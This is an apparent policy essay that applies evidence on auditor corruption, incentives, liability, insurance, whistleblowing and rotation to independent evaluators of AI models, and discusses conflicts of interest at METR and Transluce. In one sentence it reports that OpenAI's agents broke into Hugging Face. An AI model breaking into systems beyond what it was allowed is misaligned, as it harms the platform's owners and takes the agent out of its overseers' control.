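Exposing false passes deters auditors only if they lose something when caught. A supervisor can pay high wages, so that a dishonest auditor has a good job to lose, or pay extra for accurate reports. It can also fine auditors or withdraw their licences. The law can let people harmed by a false pass sue the auditor, and can reward insiders who expose one. Much of the field evidence on pay comes from hospital buyers, police officers and tax collectors, who, like auditors, can profit from doing their jobs dishonestly.

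### Higher wages

Becker and Stigler argue for high pay because an official caught taking bribes loses the job. The pay premium is part of the penalty F in the inequality for a corrupt deal, so its effect depends on the chance of detection, p. Suppose an evaluator earns $100,000 a year more than they could elsewhere and expects to stay for five years. They would lose $500,000 if caught, but if the chance of getting caught is 2%, this offsets only $10,000 of a bribe. A raise also adds little when checks are so thorough that hardly anyone would cheat anyway.

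Public hospitals in Buenos Aires fit this pattern. In *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) studied the prices these hospitals paid for basic supplies during a crackdown in 1996 and 1997. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10% below their starting level. At the height of the crackdown, wages made no difference to prices. When auditing eased to an intermediate level, 10% higher wages were associated with prices at least 2% lower. Prices are an indirect measure of corruption, because careless buying also raises them. U4's *Pay for honesty*, a policy brief on the hospital research, concludes that pay raises are likely to fail where officials expect no punishment, and recommends combining them with audits and prosecution.

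In July 2010 Ghana doubled police salaries, partly to reduce bribery on the roads, but did not strengthen enforcement. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang) uses truck drivers' records of 2,147 trips between Ghana and Burkina Faso to compare Ghana's police with its customs officers and with officials in Burkina Faso, none of whom got the raise. After the raise, Ghana's police spent 19% longer arguing for each bribe and took 25% to 28% more per stop, or about 25 US cents. They let more trucks through for free but also stopped trucks more often, so drivers paid as many bribes as before and more money in total.

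The raise clearly did not reduce police bribes, though the exact increase is uncertain because they may already have been rising faster than customs bribes. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the raise changed the income that officers felt they deserved. The drivers in the study had their papers in order, so the police were extorting money rather than taking bribes to overlook offences. The result may therefore not apply well to an auditor tempted to give a false pass. *Revisiting the Link between Politicians' Salaries and Corruption* (Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani, 2026) describes the findings on politicians' pay as mixed.

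### Paying for each fault

A supervisor could instead pay the auditor a bonus for each fault found. An auditor who hides a fault then loses the bonus, so the client must offer a larger bribe. In the earlier invented example, with a 20% chance of detection, the auditor would accept as little as $1 million and the client would pay up to $30 million. A $5 million bonus raises the auditor's minimum to $6 million. If the two sides split the gain equally, the bribe rises from $15.5 million to $18 million and the client still gets its false pass. The bonus would prevent the deal only if the client were unwilling to pay $6 million.

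Both outcomes occurred in an experiment with property tax collectors in Punjab, Pakistan. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2015, *Tax Farming Redux*) worked with the provincial government to randomly assign 218 of its 482 tax units to performance pay for two years. Each three-person team received, on average, 30% of the revenue it collected above a predicted amount, and many collectors at least doubled their salaries. Revenue in these units grew 46% faster than in the others.

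Performance pay raised revenue by ending corrupt deals on a small number of valuable properties, which collectors began to tax at their true value. Their owners paid much more tax but did not report higher bribes. Most other owners paid the same tax as before but said the going rate for a bribe had risen by about 32%, or $6. Bribes also became more frequent.

An auditor can also earn a fault bonus by inventing faults, or demand money for leaving them out. Polinsky and Shavell show how this weakens the incentive to obey the law. If offenders pay $1,000 on average and innocent people lose an average of $200 to false accusations or extortion, breaking the rules costs only $800 more than following them. Punishing extortion can make matters worse in their model, because some enforcers would stop demanding money and falsely report people instead.

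A right of appeal limits how far an auditor can exaggerate. Mishra and Mookherjee, in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, consider a firm that can appeal at a cost A and wins with probability x, in which case it recovers the cost. The inspector can then overstate the firm's fine by up to

**A(1 − x)/x**

before an appeal becomes worthwhile. If an appeal costs $1 million, an inspector can add about $110,000 when wronged firms win 90% of the time, and $4 million when they win 20% of the time. Mishra and Mookherjee suggest lowering the official fines to allow for what inspectors extort, so that firms end up paying the right amount in total. That might restore deterrence, but it would leave the auditors just as dishonest.

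Quotas can produce the same abuse as bonuses. Sanchez de la Sierra studied Congolese traffic police whose managers expected them to bring in a set number of drivers. An experiment that lowered the quota suggested that the quota had increased false allegations faster than true ones. An AI evaluator paid for each dangerous behaviour found could similarly try thousands of strange prompts and report harmless oddities as threats.

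### Paying for agreement with a back-check

Paying auditors for accuracy removes the reward for inventing faults. The table compares two $50,000 bonuses, assuming a back-checker examines every report and is always right.

| What is true | What the auditor reports | Bonus for each fault | Bonus for matching the back-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client meets the standard | Pass | $0 | $50,000 |
| Client meets the standard | Fail | $50,000 | $0 |
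| Client falls short | Pass | $0 | $0 |
| Client falls short | Fail | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Under the fault bonus, an auditor always earns more by failing the client. When pay depends on the back-check, the auditor earns more by reporting honestly, whether that means passing or failing the client. A large enough bribe could still outweigh $50,000, but an auditor has nothing to gain by falsely accusing a client that refuses to pay.

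The back-check has to be right more often than wrong, both for good clients and for bad ones. If a back-checker misses 70% of real dangers, an auditor who finds one and reports it would match the back-check only 30% of the time and earn $15,000 on average, while staying silent would earn $35,000 on average. The pay scheme would then encourage the false passes it was meant to prevent. If the back-checker favours the client, the auditor earns the most by favouring the client too.

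Pollution readings suit this kind of pay because an engineer can repeat them fairly reliably, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. Model evaluations are harder to check by repetition because a good evaluator may find a danger that most others would miss. The back-checker could finish its own tests before seeing the evaluator's evidence, then try to reproduce any danger the evaluator reported. The evaluator would receive full pay for a reproducible finding, even if the back-checker's own tests had missed it.

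The Pakistani experiment shows that adding accuracy to a pay formula does not always make reports more accurate. One group of collectors earned the same share of revenue as another, but could also gain or lose three-quarters of their base salary depending on taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of their assessments. An independent survey measured both. Satisfaction improved slightly, but Khan and colleagues found little difference in accuracy, and revenue rose by less than in the other group. This may be because the score covered a whole tax unit of 2,000 to 10,000 properties, so correcting one assessment barely affected it. An AI evaluator writes far fewer reports, so it would be easier to tie pay to each one.

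Accuracy pay must also reward auditors for looking for faults. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, modelled a pollution inspector and found that a heavier penalty for corruption could increase pollution. For example, an inspector who searches for violations in the hope of a bribe may stop looking if the penalty removes that hope and nothing replaces it. They still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it.

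### Can a supervisor close one of very few auditors?

Losing a licence can cost an auditor far more than a fine, but the threat is weaker when the supervisor cannot easily replace the auditor. In the invented example, the auditor's penalties totalled $20 million. Suppose $15 million of that is the value of its licence, and the auditor expects the supervisor to revoke the licence in only one in five proven cases. The average penalty per proven case then falls to $8 million, and the chance of detection needed to deter an unpaid false pass rises from 15% to 37.5%.

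Arthur Andersen is the best-known audit firm to collapse. In 2001 it paid a $7 million fine over its false reports on Waste Management and stayed in business. In June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a supervisor would deliberately close a big auditor for false passes. It is also hard to tell whether Andersen's collapse made other auditors more honest, because the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms began at the same time.

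Andersen's collapse left four large firms, so closing another would do more harm. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors let it avoid a trial by paying $456 million. Many commentators attributed this to fear of leaving only three large firms.

The German regulator also did not close EY's German firm over Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in June 2020. Wirecard had disclosed that €1.9 billion of its cash and half its revenue did not exist, after more than a decade of clean audit reports from EY. In April 2023 the regulator fined EY Germany €500,000 and banned it from taking on new public-interest audit clients for two years, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. EY could still renew its existing contracts. The regulator also fined five current and former employees. It did not rule on whether EY had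 acted intentionally or negligently, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

Clients may have punished EY more than the regulator did. Commerzbank, the asset manager DWS and the state-owned bank KfW all left, and EY won no significant new audit clients between the scandal and the ban. In the inequality, L probably exceeded F. But these clients had shareholders and lenders who wanted a credible auditor. An AI developer under less pressure from outsiders might prefer an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

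A ban on new clients would have little effect on an AI evaluator that works for the same two or three developers every year. The supervisor could instead bar the evaluator from working for the developer it had wrongly passed, which would remove the future business that created the conflict of interest. The supervisor could also suspend the people responsible, or withdraw permission for only one kind of test. These penalties are milder than closing the evaluator, but the supervisor is more likely to impose them.

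The threat to close an audit firm would also be more believable if there were more qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose rapidly expanding AI auditing and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Expansion is safer, though, if developers cannot shop among the new auditors for a lenient one.

### Suing the auditor

Investors or accident victims can sue an auditor themselves, so legal liability does not depend on a supervisor's willingness to act. Liability can also cost an auditor more than a regulator's fine. However, claimants have to show that the auditor did something wrong and that this caused their loss, and the auditor can delay payment for years.

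The Wirecard litigation shows how slow this can be. In October 2026, more than six years after the collapse, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ended a test case against EY that was meant to settle questions common to many investors' claims. The court found the case inadmissible, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026), and investors' lawyers planned to resume individual lawsuits that had been on hold. *Wirecard* (Schebitz, 2026) explains that the old version of the German law on such test cases did not cover claims against the auditor. The decision was procedural and did not clear EY of responsibility.

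Proving fault could be even harder in AI, because there is no settled standard for a rigorous evaluation and an evaluator can argue that its methods were as good as anyone's. Developers have a similar defence. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, American law generally makes them liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. A small evaluator also could not pay the damages from even a modest disaster. The threat of ruinous lawsuits might even drive careful evaluators out of the field and leave those with little to lose.

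### Requiring developers to buy insurance

AI Frontiers favours compulsory liability insurance. A developer would need a policy covering harm from its models, and the insurer would assess the risk before setting a price. If a model had a 2% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss, but a false evaluation put the chance at 0.5%, the insurer would charge about $5 million instead of $20 million and lose an average of $15 million a year. It would therefore want an honest evaluator.

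The proposal depends on the developer being liable in the first place, since an insurer pays only what its customer would have owed. If the developer is liable, insurance could help prevent accidents as well as pass on their cost. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner has no financial reason to consider them. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood has a reason to consider every house, because it pays for all the fires. An insurer of several AI developers might likewise fund safety research that would benefit them all.

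Insurance is most likely to improve evaluations when losses are moderate and frequent enough for insurers to learn from their mistakes. HSB, part of the insurance group Munich Re, has started selling AI liability cover to small and medium businesses. AI Central's *The coverage gap* lists expected claims, such as water damage after a chatbot writes faulty installation instructions for an appliance. An insurer that misjudged those risks would soon find out from the claims it received.

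A catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $500,000. The insurer would have no reason to pay $5 million for an evaluation that could lead to the safeguard, even though the public would gain ten times that amount.

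Because disasters are rare, insurers also learn little about whether their evaluators are any good. If five developers each ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster every year, there would be a 90% chance of no disaster in 20 years. Even if the true risk were five times higher, the chance would be 61%. An insurer that badly underestimated the risk could therefore collect premiums for 20 years and look as careful as its rivals.

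The conflict of interest could move from the evaluator to the insurer. Developers would choose their insurer, and one with undemanding evaluators could win customers from its competitors by offering a lower price and less trouble. The insurer's own money would be at risk, but managers who expected to leave before a disaster might not worry much about that.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that this market took about 20 years to mature, and says that even then insurers never became able to verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it, so they priced the risk without reducing it. CSIS adds that insurers cannot see how their customers control AI systems, or whether the controls they describe exist. Insurers may therefore need honest evaluations before they are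 willing to sell the insurance that is supposed to produce them.

The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide such requests quickly, and to require the frontier companies they buy from to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. This requirement would create demand for insurance, but it would not ensure that anyone offered a policy large enough to matter.

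Two other proposals would make it harder to shop for a lenient insurer. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for disasters, in which developers would pay a fee for every training run above a set size. The fee would depend on the risk, which Trout suggests could be measured by the amount of computing used. The programme would cover losses too large for private insurers, but a fee based on computing alone would not reward a developer for making its model safer. It would also give developers a reason to lobby the officials who set it.

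The other proposal would make AI companies share liability for each other's catastrophes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that they would then have a reason to monitor one another and might form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. AI companies understand the technology, so they could be good at spotting a rival's weak safeguards. But they could also agree to keep standards low, so an outside body would still need to check the insurer's evaluations.

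### Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers

People inside a company often know about a false pass long before a supervisor could discover it. If 12 people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. That would be just enough to rule out a bribe in the invented example. In practice their decisions are not independent, because they work for the same employer and may all fear losing their jobs.

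In their 2010 paper *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who exposed the frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the news media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. These figures leave out frauds that nobody discovered, so they do not measure how much fraud each group could have found.

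Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. American law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of what the government recovers. These lawsuits are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap is large. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties after coming forward.

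A whistleblower reward could encourage false accusations, as a bonus for each fault does. The American schemes limit this risk by paying only when a case succeeds. But if an AI developer's evaluation is voluntary, a false pass may not lead to a fine from which the government could pay a reward. A supervisor could instead pay a fixed sum for evidence that a back-checker confirmed.

AI laboratory staff now have patchy legal protection as whistleblowers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In the European Union, a general whistleblower law that also protects contractors was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives'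 *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers but did not become law.

These protections don't cover outside evaluators well. SB 53 covers a developer's employees, so it would not help someone at an evaluation firm whose manager softened a report to keep a client. General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and softening a voluntary evaluation may be legal. Confidentiality agreements with the developer may also discourage evaluators from speaking out. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided that auditors follow established practices. A supervisory body could also reject any evaluation unless the contract let everyone on the evaluation team report concerns to it directly, without permission from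 their employer or the developer.

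## Rotation, cooling-off periods and personal ties

Four kinds of rule try to stop auditors from developing reasons to favour a client, whereas rewards and penalties act on auditors who may already have such reasons. Firm rotation requires a client to change its audit firm after a set number of years. Partner rotation keeps the firm but changes the person in charge of the audit. A cooling-off period delays job moves between an auditor and its client. Bans on other services stop an audit firm from also selling the client things like consulting or bookkeeping.

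The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and its accompanying rules introduced or tightened three of these for companies listed in the United States. The European Union adopted all four for listed companies, banks and insurers in a reform that took effect in 2016.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Firm rotation | None | After 10 years, though member states may allow up to 20 if the client invites rival bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit |
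| Partner rotation | After 5 years, then 5 years away | After 7 years, then 3 years away |
| Cooling-off period | One year before a member of the audit team may take a senior finance job at the client | Two years before the partner in charge may take a senior job at the client |
| Other services | Bans a list that includes bookkeeping and internal audit | Bans a longer list, and caps fees for permitted services at 70% of the average audit fee |

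A new auditor has no friends among the client's managers and no earlier decisions to defend. In Moore and colleagues' account of Enron, each year's concession made the next one harder to refuse, and a new auditor could have ended the pattern. But a new auditor also knows less about where the client's problems are likely to be and has to rely more on what the client chooses to explain.

### Bribery between strangers

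No court will enforce a bribe, so each side has to trust the other to keep the bargain. Germany's federal government regularly moves officials between posts, partly to stop that trust from forming. Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. One player, acting as a firm, could send money to another, acting as a public official. The official could keep or refuse the money, then chose between two decisions. The one the firm wanted cost the official a little and harmed the other participants. An official who kept the money did not have to do anything in return.

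Some participants kept the same partner for the whole experiment, while others got a new one every round. Changing partners every round cut the average bribe by almost half and the number of harmful decisions by about two-thirds.

Later experiments found similar effects, though not always for both firms and officials. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when dealing with strangers. German players in the role of firms expected this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), officials committed themselves to reciprocating any bribe they accepted. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer.

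These games probably exaggerate what rotation can do for audits. The players changed partners every round, but an auditor with a five-year term has time to build trust and can then tell their successor how things work. The officials in the games also had nothing to learn about the firms, so no expertise was lost when they rotated. And the games tested bribery, which needs trust, rather than the false passes that auditors give unprompted to keep a client. Gujarat's old audit system had compulsory rotation, and false passes were still common.

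### Partner rotation in China

Partner rotation was long hard to study in most countries because audit reports did not name the partners. Chinese reports name both the partner who runs the audit and the one who reviews it, as CUHK Business School explains, and Chinese rules require both to rotate.

In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor makes to a client's draft accounts before publication. Outsiders do not normally see these adjustments. Under mandatory rotation, they were significantly more common in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

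The increase in adjustments in the new partner's first year is expected from a fresh look at the accounts. The increase in the departing partner's last year is more surprising. Lennox and colleagues describe an argument that rotation works as a form of peer review. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon go through the files has a reason to correct them first. If so, rotation is partly a back-check by someone who will be responsible for the same accounts next year. The departing partner may also care less about annoying a client they are about to lose. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the number of adjustments, but both imply that much of the benefit comes around the handover.

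Partner rotation seems to help only in some places. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 Chinese listed companies between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality rose in the three years after a change of partner, mostly in provinces with less developed legal systems where no small group of firms dominated auditing. It did not rise where the legal system was more developed or where a few large firms did most of the audits.

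This is discouraging because AI evaluation is also a concentrated market. However, the large Chinese firms may already have had good internal reviews, leaving less for a new partner to find. A young evaluation organisation without such reviews might gain more from rotation.

It also matters whether the old partner can come back. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that Chinese partners who returned to a former client after their time away tended to treat it more favourably, judging by how often they gave something other than a clean opinion. The break itself may not have made them lenient, since clients may have asked for the partners they found easiest to deal with. But a few years away evidently did not end these partners' ties to their clients.

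### Changing the whole firm

Italy has required listed companies to change their audit firm since 1975. Each appointment lasted three years and the client could renew it twice, so a firm had to leave after nine. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, a 2015 paper by Mara Cameran and three co-authors, looked for side effects of this rule. In their first year, new firms charged about 16% less than the firms they replaced, although they spent about 17% more hours on the work than usual. They then raised their fees. Departing firms charged about 7% more than normal in their last year without working longer. Judging by accruals, the accounts also looked less reliable in the first three years after a change than later.

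This is the low-balling that Linda DeAngelo described, so firm rotation can briefly make an auditor more dependent on the client.

A second Italian study, which Cameran published with Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta in 2016, found that auditors became stricter in their last three-year term. The client could no longer reward them with a renewal, so R, the future business at stake, was close to zero. The two results suggest that Italy might have done better with a single long appointment that the client could neither renew nor end. The auditor would have nothing to gain from pleasing the client in any year, and would have time to learn the client's business.

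The United States considered firm rotation twice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, to study rotation. The office reported in 2003 that rotation might not be the most efficient way to make auditors independent, given its cost and the loss of auditors' knowledge of their clients. Nearly all the large audit firms it surveyed expected the first year of an audit to cost at least 20% more. These firms had an interest in keeping their clients, but the Italian figures on hours suggest their estimate was not far off.

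In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board again asked for comments on mandatory auditor rotation. By then the 100 largest American companies had kept the same auditor for an average of 28 years. Most of the several hundred replies opposed rotation, and in 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring it. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the idea early in 2014.

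European lawmakers reached the opposite conclusion after the financial crisis, in which governments had to rescue banks that had recently received clean audit reports. They worried that auditors were too close to clients they had served for decades, and hoped that rotation would let smaller audit firms win work from the four largest. The European Commission proposed a six-year limit. After heavy lobbying, governments and the European Parliament settled on ten years, with the extensions in the table.

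After the Wirecard scandal, Germany abolished the extensions in 2021 and shortened the limit for partners to five years. The effect of the European rule is hard to isolate because it was introduced alongside the new limits on other services, and because a client that leaves one of the four largest firms usually has to choose among the other three.

### Selling the client something else

Other services that an auditor sells to a client increase R without appearing in the audit fee, but the evidence that they made auditors lenient is weak. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported that companies that bought more of these services showed more signs of managing their profits. The same year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam found no link between fees for these services and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail.

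Banning auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit can still make sense on weak evidence, because the ban usually does little harm. The client can buy its consulting from another firm, and the auditor keeps its knowledge of the client. An AI evaluator might be tempted to sell monitoring software, staff training or help with designing safeguards to a developer it evaluates. It could then end up judging its own work and protecting a second source of income.

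AI evaluators have set their own limits. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a market-rate fee for its evaluations but refuses grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. This is close to the accountants' ban, but a developer could still buy other work under a contract. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* lets the laboratory sell developers products as well as evaluations, as long as it publishes the share of its income that comes from them. Transluce had received no money directly from developers in 2025.

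### Analysts who join the companies they rate

Much of the evidence on job moves comes from credit rating agencies, because their analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared each analyst's ratings of a future employer with other agencies' ratings of the same company. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated their ratings of future employers, and those ratings became less informative about the company's credit. The analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies.

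Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) gives a more favourable picture. Kempf followed analysts at Moody's who rated complex securities backed by loans, and found that those who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues. Banks seem to want people who can judge risk well, so the prospect of a job at a bank can give an analyst a reason to do careful work.

Both findings can be true. Suppose an analyst rates 50 securities, two of which belong to a future employer. A typical colleague misjudges ten of the 50. The analyst works hard to impress the market and misjudges only four of the other 48, but rates both of the future employer's securities too highly. That makes six errors in total, so the analyst looks more accurate than the colleague despite favoring the future employer. An average over all of an analyst's ratings can hide this favoritism, but the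 comparison that Cornaggia and co-authors made would reveal it.

The kind of employer probably matters too. Ed deHaan and three co-authors found in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement than their colleagues. A law firm has little reason to resent this, since tough enforcement brings it clients. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator may resent a tough report, because the report was about the developer itself.

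An AI evaluator is in a worse position than Kempf's analysts. The analysts rated many securities, so they could show their skill by rating most of them accurately and still favour a prospective employer on a few. An embedded assessor may spend months on a single developer that is also one of the most attractive employers in the field, so any wish to impress the developer and any wish to please it affect the same report. The developer also sees the evaluator's methods up close, so it can recognise a skilled evaluator before events prove the report right.

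### Who funds and staffs the evaluators

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) includes a map, published on 28 November, of the financial and personal ties between AI companies, charities and the evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Investors in AI companies also fund charities, many of which are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations and careers. The charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at a charity that funds AI safety.

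Bak-Coleman argues that the public would not accept such a structure in other industries. If oil companies' investors funded a charity that funded the companies' inspectors, few people would call the inspectors independent. Bak-Coleman does not accuse particular people of dishonesty, and acknowledges that the map is incomplete and that AI did much of the work of drawing it.

The map shows where pressure could come from, but not whether any evaluator has given way to it. Finding that out would require comparing reports, as the studies of credit ratings did. If evaluators with ties to a developer were consistently gentler with it than other evaluators were, that would be evidence of bias. Few developers have had two independent evaluations of the same model, so nobody can yet make that comparison well.

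METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, has received the most attention. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

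*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. The essay quotes METR's statement that some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

Gyges also traces some of METR's money, through a research programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the funders always meant this grant for METR, but concedes there is no proof. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says that many of its team members have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

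### METR's rules and a job offer from Anthropic

METR has stricter rules about money than most of its peers. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. By contrast, Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and another 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. METR does accept large amounts of free model use from developers. Gyges puts the value of this use in the millions of dollars. METR can't spend it on rent or salaries, so a developer that withdrew it would make METR's research harder but would not threaten its payroll.

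METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest from personal ties where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Under its policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff should write down the full details of any conflict and how the person who has it contributed. They should then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this record would trust the assessment materially less.

The test covers friendships and past jobs that a list of banned interests might miss. But METR's staff have to imagine what an outsider would think, and people who work among AI researchers may find such ties more ordinary than an outsider would. METR could ask a few real outsiders, such as auditors from another industry, to read the details and decide.

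METR applied the policy when it assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company estimating how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

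Turning the offer down removed the biggest reward for a soft report, but Cornaggia and co-authors found favouritism before analysts changed jobs, and someone in job talks does not yet know how they will end. The colleague's review was a sensible check, but it may have been better at catching errors in the work than at noticing questions the person had not asked. The reviewer's organisation also hoped to be given access again. Outsiders cannot repeat the review because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

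Under a stricter professional rule, American accountants who are discussing a job with an audit client must tell their firm and stop working on that audit until they have turned the job down or stopped seeking it. METR could easily adopt the same rule if it had someone to take over. On a team of two or three, losing one person could leave a large gap in the assessment. A developer could even cause this by making a well-timed job offer to the evaluator it most wanted removed, so the contract should also bar the developer from recruiting team members.

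### Why evaluators want people from the laboratories

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. The argument has some merit, because an outsider may not know which internal records would reveal a problem, or may accept an explanation that someone who had trained large models would find implausible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators understand how evaluations go wrong and that they be independent, which it says rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate.

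Most of that expertise is useful at any developer, though. Someone who has just left Anthropic could help assess OpenAI or Google while staying away from Anthropic for a few years, so long as they had sold their Anthropic shares. They might be biased against a former rival, but a colleague with a different history could check for that.

Evaluators do not always keep this distance. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) describes a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and was then credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI before co-writing a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal PNAS treats any interest from the previous 48 months as relevant, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum's standard covers only current jobs.

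A cooling-off period for people leaving an evaluator would be harder to impose. A one-year ban on all jobs at developers would cost someone who could earn $300,000 a year more there that full amount, and some good candidates would never apply to the evaluator. A ban covering only the developer they had assessed would leave them free to join any other. It would remove the temptation that Cornaggia and co-authors found and keep most of the incentive to do good work that Kempf found.

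### Rotation with only a few evaluators

Rotating evaluation organisations would reduce the value of a developer's future business to each of them, and the reduction would be larger if more organisations took turns. Suppose that an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and discounts future income at 10% a year. If it could keep the work forever, the future business would be worth $10 million. Suppose instead that each organisation serves for three years at a time, and that the developer can refuse to have one back. When an organisation writes the last report of its term, the chance to return is worth about $4.3 million if two organisations alternate, $2.4 million if three take turns and $0.2 million if ten do.

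So rotating among three organisations would be worthwhile, because it would remove about three-quarters of the temptation. But there may not be three that can do the same work. Anthropic lists METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among its outside evaluators. If SecureBio replaced METR, Anthropic might get a better assessment of biological risks but a worse one of whether its agents could escape control.

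Each new evaluator would also need time to learn the developer's systems. If that took four weeks of an eleven-week assessment, more than a third of the time would be gone before the evaluator could test anything difficult. METR has about 35 staff, according to Gyges, so it could not easily make up the time by assigning more people.

Compulsory rotation of evaluation organisations every few years is therefore impractical for now, at least for the most specialised work. Changing the lead evaluator is much easier, even in an organisation of METR's size, and the Chinese evidence for doing so is better than the Italian evidence for changing the firm. At each change of lead, a supervisor could also bring in a second organisation just to read the files and question both the old and new leads. The old lead would know that an outsider was going to examine their work, and the developer would not have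 to teach a whole new team how its systems run.

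## What disclosure does and does not fix

Evaluators who cannot avoid a conflict of interest usually disclose it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy relies at least partly on disclosure. Disclosure is easy, and a small field can adopt it without losing any experts. But the conflict remains, and disclosing it helps only if somebody reads the disclosure and acts on it.

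An auditor can disclose its interests, the name of the person responsible for the report, or the results of the audit and their limits.

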